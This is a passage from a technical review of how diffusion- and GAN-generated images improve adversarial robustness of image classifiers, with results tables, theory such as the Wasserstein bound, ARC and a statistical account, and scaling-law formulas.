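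Training on generated images alone is a more direct test. The 28-layer network reached 58.43% on the real test set when trained on a million DDPM images, four points more than when trained on the 50,000 originals. It reached only 43.34% when trained on a million BigGAN images, although it was about 95% robust on new BigGAN images. The BigGAN images were apparently so similar to one another that a network could classify them robustly without learning much about real photographs.

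### When generated images should be enough

Gowal and colleagues also worked out conditions under which training on generated images would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. For a network of limited size, the two training problems are identical if the ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly and the generator produces each realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.

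A network of unlimited size does not need as good a generator. The generator must have some chance, however small, of producing images close to any realistic one. It must also never produce an image that the ordinary classifier mislabels and that is within the attacker's budget of a realistic image. Such an image would enter the training set with a wrong label, and the network could not fit both that label and the correct label of the nearby realistic image. Without such conflicts, the network can reduce its error to zero around everything the generator can produce, including the realistic images.

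This is their explanation for why blurry images help at all, but those images do not strictly meet the conditions. Within a class, they vary in only 200 of 3,072 directions, so they cannot closely match the fine detail of most photographs. The conditions also do not solve the original puzzle, because they require that the generator can produce realistic images it was never trained on, which nobody can guarantee from 50,000 examples.

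The experiments tested how much it matters when a condition fails:

- **Wrong labels.** A much weaker ordinary classifier, with an accuracy of 74.47%, labelled the DDPM images. The 28-layer network still reached 58.15%, compared with 60.73% with the accurate labels. A 70-layer network with 267 million parameters reached 59.83% instead of 63.58%. Both were still more robust than the best earlier network without extra images, which fits the finding of Uesato and colleagues that adversarial training tolerates many wrong labels.
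- **An inaccurate generator.** Here BigGAN's images played the part of reality, so that the experimenters could control how closely the training data matched it. They trained networks on mixtures of blurry and BigGAN images and tested them on unseen BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images rose, networks of all sizes came close to zero error under attack.
- **Missing coverage.** The training set was 99% blurry images, and the remaining 1% contained BigGAN images from between zero and ten classes. Adding classes helped large networks much more than small ones. With all ten, the 70-layer network was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18.

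They did not test the condition about conflicting labels separately, because breaking it has the same effect as wrong labels. The two tests with BigGAN support the theory about network size. However, BigGAN images are unusually easy to classify robustly, so the near-zero errors are weak evidence about real photographs.

### From 57.14% to 66.10%

With a million DDPM images, the 70-layer network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.14% to 63.58%. With 100 million images and five times as much training, it reached 66.10%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 88.74%. The longer run processed 100 million images in total, so each generated image appeared less than once on average.

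A ResNet-18 trained with the 100 million images reached 58.50%, more than the previous record for a 70-layer network without extra images. The 66.10% result slightly exceeded the 65.87% reached by the best network trained with 500,000 web images, even though the generator had used only CIFAR-10. The network trained with web images was still more accurate on clean images, at 91.10%.

Generated images are somewhat less useful, one for one, than the long run makes them look. In the preprint's experiments with the 28-layer network, a million DDPM images gave 60.73%, while half a million web images gave 63.05%. The network needed 100 million generated images and the longer training to reach 63.38%.

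Misleading gradients do not seem to explain the gains. The Square Attack, which does not use gradients, did not fool the strongest networks on any image that the gradient attacks had missed.

Diffusion images helped on other datasets too:

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 30.03% | 33.49% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 56.83% | 60.90% |
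| TinyImageNet, 8/255 | 21.56% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.44% | 45.30% |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small images. The generator used for it had trained on all of ImageNet, which added outside information, so this result does not show the effect of images generated from the original training set alone.

On ImageNet, five million generated images added only 0.86 points to a 152-layer network. The gain was 2.27 points when training was half as long, so some of the early benefit may have come from faster learning. A 50-layer network improved by just 0.18 points, which Gowal and colleagues consider consistent with their theory, in which smaller networks benefit less from an imperfect generator. The amount of data may also matter. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so adding five million makes the training set only about five times as large, while adding a million to CIFAR-10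 makes it 21 times as large.

### Why ordinary augmentation had failed

Defenders can also vary their training images without a generator. Besides mixup, common methods include Cutout, which blanks out a patch of an image, and CutMix, which replaces a patch with a piece of another image. These methods work well in ordinary training, but Rice and colleagues had found that they did not beat early stopping in adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that these methods can beat early stopping if training also uses weight averaging.

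CutMix keeps a network's robust accuracy near its peak for the rest of training, when it would normally decline, but does not raise the peak. This has no advantage over stopping early unless training also averages the network's weights, in which case the final network combines many good versions of itself. With ordinary cropping, the later versions have overfitted, and including too many of them makes the average worse.

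With cropping alone, the best setting averaged the model's weights over roughly the last 130 updates, but with CutMix, longer averages kept improving the result, up to at least 1,000 updates.

Averaging versions of a model helps most if they make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots from one CutMix run, all with about the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly under attack. Averaging the snapshots' predictions would correct some of these errors, and averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect if the network's output changes almost linearly between them.

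Without averaging, a 28-layer network trained with CutMix was about 52.5% robust, slightly worse than with cropping. With averaging, it reached 57.50%, compared with 54.44% for cropping. The 70-layer network improved from 57.14% to 60.07%. Mixup raised robustness by less than a percentage point, possibly because blending two images destroys fine detail that CutMix preserves within each patch.

The effects of CutMix and generated images partly overlap. The preprint reports that DDPM images also stopped robust overfitting, but images from BigGAN and VDVAE did not. Adding CutMix to a million DDPM images raised the 70-layer network from 63.58% to 64.20% but left the 28-layer network at 60.73%.

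### Distance between real and generated images

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, the Princeton-led group of Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) studied how much robustness a classifier trained on generated images keeps on real ones. They defined a classifier's average robustness, Rob, as the average distance from an example to the nearest input that the classifier labels wrongly.

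For a classifier trained only on generated images, robustness on real images is at least

$$\text{Rob on the training images}\;-\;\text{generalisation penalty}\;-\;\text{shift penalty}$$

The generalisation penalty is the difference between the generated images used in training and new ones from the same generator. It usually shrinks as the generator supplies more images. The shift penalty is the difference between generated and real images, and only a better generator can reduce it.

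Their theorem limits the shift penalty. Imagine turning the real images of each class into generated images of the same class while changing them as little as possible. The average change, over all classes, is the conditional Wasserstein distance W. If the classes are equally common in both sets, then for any classifier h,

$$\big|\text{Rob}(h,\text{real})-\text{Rob}(h,\text{generated})\big|\le W$$

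The proof pairs each real image with the generated image it turns into. An attacker can change the real image into its generated partner, and then into the partner's nearest adversarial example, so the shortest successful attack on the real image is no longer than these two steps combined. Averaging over all pairs gives one half of the inequality, and swapping the roles of the real and generated images gives the other.

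If W is 0.01 and attacks on generated images need an average change of 0.05, attacks on real images need an average change of at least 0.04. The theorem bounds only this average, and a classifier with a high average can still fail on many images at a fixed budget such as 8/255. W is hard to estimate from samples because two finite sets of photographs differ greatly pixel by pixel even if both are real.

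Sehwag and colleagues therefore devised a measure called ARC. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both within a budget ε. If the two kinds of image are very similar, a small change is enough to make them indistinguishable, and the discriminator's accuracy quickly falls to 50%. ARC adds up how far its accuracy stays above that level as the budget grows:

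$$\text{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\Big(\text{best accuracy under attack}(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

Without the attacks, even a four-layer discriminator recognised every generator's output almost perfectly, so it could not rank the generators.

To test the measure, they trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on a million images from each of seven generators and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. DDPM is the only diffusion model among them, and the other six are GANs:

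| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generative models correctly, while FID did badly. FID placed WGAN-ALP last, even though training on its images gave robust accuracy 11 points higher than training on those of DiffBigGAN, which has a far better FID. A perfect ranking of seven would rarely arise by chance, but this one comes from a single dataset. Sehwag and colleagues proved that W is at least four times ARC, but this is only a lower bound, so a low ARC does not guarantee that the generated images are close to the real ones. The discriminator also does not check whether the images have the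 right labels.

As in the DeepMind experiments, DDPM images were better for training than the real training set, which gave the same ResNet-18 only 48.7%.

Sehwag and colleagues trained a larger network on a mix of real and DDPM images, and it reached 60.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.0% clean accuracy. Their comparison figures without generated images are 53.1% and 84.9%. These match the published TRADES network from 2019, so differences in training may account for part of the 7.5-point gain. StyleGAN images lowered robust accuracy to 52.5%, whereas Gowal and colleagues had gained 3.73 points from StyleGAN2. Gowal and colleagues adjusted the mix of real and generated images for each generator and found that the best mix varied, which may explain the difference.

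The gain was again tiny on ImageNet, from 28.1% to 28.4%, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and an attack budget of only 2/255.

Generated images also raised certified accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues trained a classifier with ten million generated images and used a form of randomized smoothing to prove it robust to L2 changes of up to 110/255 (about 0.43) on 66.2% of CIFAR-10 test images. At the same limit, Carmon and colleagues' training method reached 58.6% without extra images and 63.8% with half a million real images from the web, again far fewer than the number of generated images.

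### What the generator adds

The generated images contain no information about real photographs beyond the training set and the assumptions researchers built into the generator. They can still help if the classifier makes poor use of the 50,000 training images and learns more from the same information in another form, or if the generator's assumptions are good ones that the classifier would not have learned on its own.

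Robust overfitting is strong evidence for the first. Unlike an overfitted network, the learner in the cloud model already uses its examples as well as it can, so resampling them doesn't help. CutMix only rearranges existing photographs, yet it gained three points once the training program averaged the parameters.

But the form in which the information returns clearly matters, because a million images from BigGAN helped much less than a million from DDPM. For diffusion models, the denoising formula shows where assumptions must come in. Given a noisy image x_t, the guess about the original that minimises the squared error on the training set is a weighted average of the training images x_i:

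$$\hat x_0=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

As the noise decreases, the training image closest to the noisy one gets almost all the weight. A diffusion model that fitted its loss perfectly would therefore reproduce training images. Real diffusion models produce new images because their networks cannot fit this function exactly, and assumptions built into the networks determine how they fill the gaps between training images. Their convolutional layers, for instance, treat a patch similarly wherever it appears, which favours new combinations of familiar local details. Training on these new images helps on the real test set, so the assumptions are at least partly right for photographs.

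Results for the 28-layer network show roughly how much different assumptions help. Treating each class as a single Gaussian added 0.93 points, cutting and pasting patches added 3.06, and the diffusion model added 6.29. Half a million web images, which contain information not in the original training set, added 8.61.

None of these experiments separates the value of the assumptions from the value of presenting the training set in more varied ways. Kua and Song (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*. They trained four kinds of generator on only the classifier's own training images, then added up to eight generated images for each real one. They studied ordinary training and measured clean accuracy, without testing any attacks.

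The results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 94.85% accuracy without generated images, and none of the four generators improved it. Adding eight DDPM images per real image gave 94.74%. With the same data, the accuracy of a Vision Transformer, a type of network with few built-in assumptions about images, rose from 85.44% to 93.31%. On a set of skin-lesion images, DDPM samples lowered the Vision Transformer's accuracy from 77.64% to 72.62%.

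ConvNeXt-V2 gained even more than the Vision Transformer, going from 82.52% to 91.94%. The Vision Transformer may have acquired the generator's assumptions about images, but that would not explain ConvNeXt-V2's gain, because convolutional networks like it and ResNet-18 already have those assumptions. Longer training is a simpler explanation for part of these gains. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the data, so adding eight generated images per real one meant nine times as many updates. When they instead added the same number of conventionally altered images, with the same number of updates, they obtained most of the largest gains without a generator.

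Their theory suggests why the effect on robust accuracy is more consistent. In it, generated data enlarges the training set but adds error because the images are slightly wrong. The possible gain is limited by how far the classifier is from the best its design could achieve, so it cannot exceed the classifier's current error. For the ResNet-18, the gain is at most 5.15 points. An adversarially trained network that fails on 45% of attacked images has far more room to improve, so it can benefit even from an imperfect generator.

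## 2022 to 2026: quality, quantity and variety of generated images

The 2021 experiments did not establish whether a classifier becomes more robust when its generated training images are more realistic (quality), more numerous (quantity) or more different from one another (variety). A new generator usually changes at least two of these at once. FID does not separate quality from variety, because unrealistic images and missing kinds of image both raise it. It also did not predict that DDPM images would train a more robust network than StyleGAN2 images.

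### A better diffusion model

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 diffusion model that needs only about 20 denoising steps per image. EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 is 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, although people cannot see the difference. Wang and colleagues used a version that takes the desired class as an input, so each image came with a label. Otherwise, they kept almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues.

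They compared their best networks with the best earlier ones that had also used generated images but no external datasets. The first three rows are for a 70-layer network and the last two for a 28-layer one:

| Dataset and budget | Earlier robust accuracy | With EDM images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.11% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 80.42% | 84.86% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 34.64% | 42.67% |
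| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 61.09% | 64.01% |
| TinyImageNet, L-infinity 8/255 | 26.66% | 31.30% |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 88.74% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.56% to 75.22% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR networks were more robust than every RobustBench entry at the time, including those trained with real images from the web.

The first four results used 50 million generated images, and the TinyImageNet result used one million. Both TinyImageNet figures come from generators trained on all of ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues trained EDM only on TinyImageNet's own 100,000 images, robust accuracy rose from 21.56% without generated images to 23.40%. The run that reached 31.30% used the same number of generated images and the same length of training, so information from outside TinyImageNet probably explains most of the difference.

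The record results combine a better generator with other changes. In a more closely matched comparison, both teams trained the 28-layer network on a million generated images for 800 passes with the same batch size. Robust accuracy was 60.73% with DDPM images and 63.96% with EDM images.

### Quality with the number of images fixed

Wang and colleagues could vary the quality of EDM's images by changing the number of denoising steps. They trained the 28-layer network on a million images each time, for 400 passes. They also tested a version of EDM that does not take a class as input, whose images a separate classifier had to label:

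| Denoising steps | FID, class given | Robust accuracy | FID, no class given | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Going from 5 to 10 steps improved robust accuracy by about five points. After that, quality made little difference, as the results for 10 and 20 steps differed by about half a point. Five repeated runs of the 20-step setting had a standard deviation of 0.12. Even the 5-step images helped, since the same network reached only 54.37% without generated images.

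Robust accuracy follows FID closely within each version, but not across versions. Training on images generated for a given class, with an FID of 2.48, produced a more robust network than training on images generated without a class, which had a better FID of 1.96. Better labels seem unlikely to explain the difference, because the classifier that labelled the second set was 96.15% accurate, and earlier experiments had found that adversarial training tolerates a much higher rate of wrong labels. Giving the generator a class may also change which images it produces.

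Improving image quality also had a small effect in a test with an older diffusion model. Better sampling methods improved its FID from 10.06 to 2.98, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%. So poor images reduce robustness a lot, but improving images that are already good adds little.

### Quantity and training length

To test quantity, Wang and colleagues kept the network, the generator and the length of training the same. Each of the 400 passes processed 50,000 images, of which 70% were generated, so every run used about 14 million generated images in total, counting repeats. The last column below divides this total by the size of the generated set:

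| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Average uses of each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | – |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 280 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 140 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 70 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 28 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 14 |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% | 2.8 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.28 |

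Without generated images, the network was most robust after 91 passes and then lost nine points. With 500,000 or more generated images, robust overfitting disappeared, and the best version came at or near the end of training.

The gains were small beyond 500,000 images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network being too small to use so much data. Training length is another limit, because a run that uses 14 million generated images cannot benefit from most of a set of 50 million.

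The one-million and five-million image sets differ in filtering as well as size. For the smaller set, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter the larger sets. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used the same images to study certified robustness, but drew its million at random to avoid the bias from filtering.

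Large sets of generated images helped more when training was longer. With 20 million generated images, the 28-layer network's robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 passes to 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 passes lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

This matters for reading the results that Huang, Chen and Lin compare in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. For the 28-layer network, they list:

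| Generated images | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The extra 19 million images alone added less than one point of the four-point rise from the first row to the last. At 400 passes, 20 million images gave only 63.69% to 64.27%, depending on the batch size. Most of the rest of the rise came with longer training, which helps more when there are many images. Doubling the number of passes from 400 to 800 added 0.6 points with one million images and 2.0 points with 20 million. The table doesn't include a run with one million images and 2,400 passes, which would show how much of the final result needs the larger set.

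Generating the images takes less computing time than training on them. Wang and colleagues report that generating 20 million images takes about 44 hours on four A100 graphics processors, while 2,400 passes of adversarial training take about 138 hours on the same number.

### The diffusion model as a guide

A diffusion model can also help without supplying any images. Huang and colleagues use its internal activity as a guide for the classifier during adversarial training:

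1. Add a little noise to a clean training image, pass it through a diffusion model whose parameters stay fixed, and record the activity in one of its middle layers.
2. Attack the image as usual, pass the attacked version through the classifier, and record the classifier's own internal activity.
3. Use a small extra network to convert the classifier's activity into the same format as the diffusion model's, and reward the classifier when the two are similar.

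The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\Big(g\big(h_{\text{classifier}}(x+\delta)\big),\;h_{\text{diffusion}}(x_t)\Big)$$

Here h is internal activity, g is the small extra network, x_t is the slightly noisy image, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1.2. The classifier learns to represent an attacked image the way the diffusion model represents the clean one. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR-10, and the finished classifier does not need the diffusion model.

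The guide raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% for a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network trained without generated images. For the 28-layer network, it added 0.74 percentage points with one million generated images and 0.55 with 20 million. It raised a Vision Transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% with 50 million images.

Two control experiments suggest that the guide helps because it learned to remove noise. When Huang and colleagues used a guide of the same design that was trained to classify noisy images instead, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without a guide. When they used features from three well-known image models that had not learned by removing noise, training collapsed within a few passes over the training data.

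### ImageNet and an attack outside the training budget

In 2021, generated images had added less than a point on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues tested four million newer ones, produced by a diffusion model called LightningDiT, on two networks. They trained against L-infinity attacks of 4/255 and also tested with L2 attacks of length 2.0, which the networks had not met in training. Each figure is an average of three runs:

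| Network | Added to adversarial training | Clean | L-infinity 4/255 | L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Nothing | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Guide | 74.53% | 51.77% | 44.65% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | Nothing | 73.75% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | Generated images | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |
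| ViT-B/16 | Guide | 76.23% | 52.95% | 55.41% |
| ViT-B/16 | Both | 76.86% | 55.53% | 55.81% |

Generated images added 4.94 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.26 for ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, against the attack used in training. These gains are much larger than in 2021, but the better generator may not be the only reason, since both networks also started from DINOv3, a model other researchers had pretrained on unlabeled images. ViT-B/16 reached 54.88% when started from DINOv3 but only 48.06% when trained from scratch.

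Against the L2 attack, generated images made the ViT-B/16 about 2.5 points less robust. The three runs with generated images varied by about a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Using the guide along with the generated images more than reversed the drop. There was a milder mismatch on CIFAR-10, where the 70-layer network trained on 50 million images beat the 28-layer one trained on 20 million by 3.4 points at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but was slightly less robust at an L2 budget of 0.5 (69.78% against 70.25%). A gain in robustness to one kind of attack may therefore not carry over to another.

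### Why image quality may not be the main cause

Huang and colleagues also examined what each method does inside a CIFAR-10 network. They found the directions in which the network's internal activity varies most, kept only the top few, and counted how many the network needed to retain 99% of its clean accuracy. They then attacked the images and found the number of directions that gave the highest robust accuracy:

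| Added to adversarial training | Directions needed for clean accuracy | Best number under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 9 |
| Generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Guide | 42 | 22 |
| Both | 15 | 23 |

Generated images concentrated class information in fewer directions, while the guide spread it over more. Both made the network more robust, so neither effect can explain robustness in general.

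Huang and colleagues link the concentration to earlier findings that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. They suggest that image quality, which most researchers had credited for the gains, may not be the most important factor, but they leave testing this to future work. The experiments with denoising steps partly support the idea. Quality clearly mattered when the images were bad, but it explains little of the difference between good generators.

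*On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) found that these images also cluster around the most typical examples of the data. In ordinary training, networks trained only on these images did worse than those trained on real ones. In adversarial training, however, a million EDM images alone produced a more robust network than the 50,000 original images. Perhaps typical, clearly labelled images do less harm when attacks already make the training data hard to fit.

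Wang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that EDM produces some images that are hard to classify robustly, because accuracy on the training set fell as they added generated images. But training accuracy would also fall if the added images were no harder than the rest, because the network could no longer memorise the whole training set.

### A statistical account

Xing, Song and Cheng explain these gains mathematically in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). They study linear models, for which they can calculate how much worse the trained model is than the best possible one. With generated data, most of this gap comes from two sources, which they call the label cost and the generator cost.

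The label cost arises because an imperfect classifier labels the generated examples. In ordinary training it cancels out the benefit. A new model trained on unlimited examples labelled by an old one just learns to copy the old one. Adversarial training can gain more, because the best robust model also depends on how the inputs are distributed, which a learner can find out without labels. In their example, the inputs follow a bell curve with covariance Σ, and the best ordinary weights are θ₀. The best robust weights are then

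$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where λ depends on the size of the attack. In a direction in which the inputs have variance s, the robust model multiplies the ordinary weight by s/(s + λ). If λ is 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with variance 0.05 keeps only 33%. The robust model relies less on directions in which real inputs hardly vary, since a small attack there is large compared with the normal variation. To do this it has to know Σ, and additional inputs help to estimate it.

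The generator cost depends on how far the generated inputs differ from real ones. With n_r real and n_g generated examples, it behaves roughly like

$$\left(\frac{n_g}{n_r+n_g}\right)^{2}b^2+\frac{v}{n_r+n_g}$$

where b is the generator's systematic error and v the random variation between examples. Suppose n_r is 100, b² is 0.02 and v is 1. The cost is 0.010 without generated examples, 0.009 with 50 and 0.017 with 1,000. A poor generator therefore helps only in small doses. Xing and colleagues prove that more examples always help if the learner also gives them the right weight. This fits the blurry images that Gowal and colleagues tried, which helped most when they made up only 20% of the training mix.

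The theory also addresses how a generator can add anything to its own training set. If most pairs of inputs are nearly uncorrelated, a generator designed around that assumption can estimate Σ better than the raw examples alone would allow. Ordinary adversarial training has no simple way to use the assumption, so it benefits from generated examples that reflect it.

Xing and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars to test the effect of poor data. They added unlabelled images, half of which showed neither class, to 1,000 labelled ones. Robust accuracy was 78.5% with 200 added images, 76.1% with 2,000 and 86.2% with 18,000. Giving the added images the best fixed weight raised robust accuracy to 79.6% with 2,000 and 87.5% with 18,000. These were real photographs, however, and the theory covers only linear models. Xing later extended the analysis to two-layer neural networks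 in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*.

### Choosing images instead of adding more

If some generated images help more than others, a defender could produce fewer but better ones. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng study this idea in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (2023). They use the cloud model, with the real classes centred at μ and −μ and the generated classes at cμ and −cμ. If c is greater than 1, the generated classes are further apart than the real ones but equally noisy, so each generated example gives more information about the direction that separates the classes. In their theorem, a number of generated examples proportional to 1/c is enough for robustness.

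A simulation in 100 dimensions supports this. Training on ten examples from the true distribution gave 68.4% robust accuracy, and training on ten generated with c = 1.5 gave 76.0%. But the simulated generator was given the true direction of μ, which a real generator has to learn from the training set.

For images, Ouyang and colleagues change the denoising process. At each step, they adjust the image slightly so that a trained network can distinguish it more easily from others in the same batch. They used this guidance with DDPM and with DDIM, a faster way of sampling from the same kind of model. The robust accuracies are for a 28-layer CIFAR-10 network, averaged over three runs:

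| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM with guidance | DDPM | DDPM with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | 58.28% | 58.62% |
| 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | 59.03% | 59.74% |

Guidance changed the result by between −0.12 and +0.71 points. The first 50,000 unguided images added about six points, and increasing the number to a million added about three more. On a traffic-sign dataset, generated images added ten points. Guidance added another 0.26, which is about the spread between runs.

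They also compared three ways of filtering guided images. One kept the images that a classifier was most certain about, and the other two kept those that would change a network's parameters most, measured with either the ordinary or the adversarial loss. With 50,000 images, the choice made a large difference: robust accuracy was 53.91% with the certainty filter, 49.47% with the ordinary-loss filter and 55.23% with the adversarial-loss filter. With a million images, all three were between 56.8% and 57.2%. The test included no unfiltered guided images, so it doesn't show whether filtering helped.

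Other researchers disagree about which images to keep. *PUMA* (2024) describes earlier work that advises removing difficult examples (those the network is most likely to get wrong) from adversarial training. Finding them requires tracking every example throughout training, which is impractical with millions of generated images. *PUMA* instead prunes by margin, the distance from an example to the decision boundary. Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) avoid most of the tracking in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* by scoring a small set of examples and extrapolating the scores to a larger one. They report shrinking the dataset while maintaining robustness.

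Examples near the boundary can also be the most useful to attack. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only some images in each batch, such as those closest to the boundary, and train on the rest unaltered. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method matched or exceeded full PGD training with up to 50% less computation for the attacks. An image can be near the boundary and still have a clear, correct label, so this result is consistent with the advice to remove difficult examples.

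In *LiBaGS*, Moturu and Goldenberg (2026) try to select generated examples that are near the boundary but still realistic. Their method looks for parts of the boundary where real examples are sparse, avoids near-duplicates, and stops when further examples add too little. They designed it for training classifiers in general, not for adversarial training in particular.

### Does variety help by itself?

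A clean test of variety would keep the number of images and their realism fixed and change only how much they differ from one another. The experiments so far come close to this in different ways, but each changes something else too:

| What the researchers changed | What they kept fixed | What else may have changed | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 500,000 distinct images | Generator, network, training length | How often each image repeats | +7.1 points |
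| 5 to 20 denoising steps | Number of images, network, training length | Variety as well as realism | +5.6 points |
| 1 million to 20 million images | Generator, network | Training length, batch size, filtering | +4.0 points |
| Guidance that separates images | Number of images, network | Realism, class separation | −0.1 to +0.7 points |

The first row is the best evidence that more distinct images help, since the network saw the same number of images in every run. But all of them came from the same generator, so the larger set only provided more draws from the same range of possible images, with fewer repeats. This mainly prevented the network from memorising the images.

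Ouyang and colleagues also compared two kinds of guidance. The first pushes all images in a batch apart, including those of the same class, which should increase variety. The second mainly separates different classes. The first gave 52.74% with 50,000 images and 56.28% with a million, while the second gave 53.19% and 56.12%. These differences are too small to clearly favor either. In a simulation, the second kind reduced variety within each class, and according to the theory behind it, the benefit comes from the distance between classes.

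Hand-designed augmentation did not improve robustness once the generated images were good. Wang and colleagues combined a million EDM images with five augmentation methods, including Cutout and CutMix. Robust accuracy was between 62.81% and 63.30%, compared with 63.35% for ordinary cropping and flipping. In 2021, CutMix had added three points for the same type of network when used without generated images. It may not have helped here because CutMix and generated images seem to address much the same problem of too few distinct images.

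## 2024 to 2026: how far more generated data can go

Robust accuracy hardly improved beyond 500,000 generated images when Wang and colleagues kept the network and the length of training fixed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) increased the network size, the number of images and the length of training together. They fitted a formula to the results that predicts the robustness of training runs too large to carry out.

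### A formula from more than 200 training runs

They trained eight WideResNets, a type of convolutional network common in this research, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The generated images came in seven levels of quality. EDM produced five of them, using 5 to 20 denoising steps, and two newer generators produced the other two. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best.

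The team made 100 million images in each of four grades and 30 million in each of the other three. They trained every network on sets of 5, 10 and 30 million images of each grade, and also on sets of 70 and 100 million for the four larger grades, for a total of 232 combinations. Each network saw almost every image only once, so a larger set always meant a longer run. The formula therefore cannot separate the value of new images from the value of more training.

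In a slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

L is the TRADES loss on the test set, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. The third is the loss that remains however large the network and the image set become. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16.

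Worse images raise the loss floor (because ε is positive) and shrink the second term, the part of the loss that more images can remove (because ζ is negative). Doubling the number of images always cuts that term by about 15%, so extra images reduce the loss by less when they are worse.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. Their largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms come to about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The formula then gives these accuracies:

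| Change to the largest run | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Twice as many images | 74.5% |
| Perfect images (FID of 0), same number | 78.0% |
| Unlimited network and images, same quality | 83.7% |
| Unlimited network and perfect, unlimited images | 89.8% |

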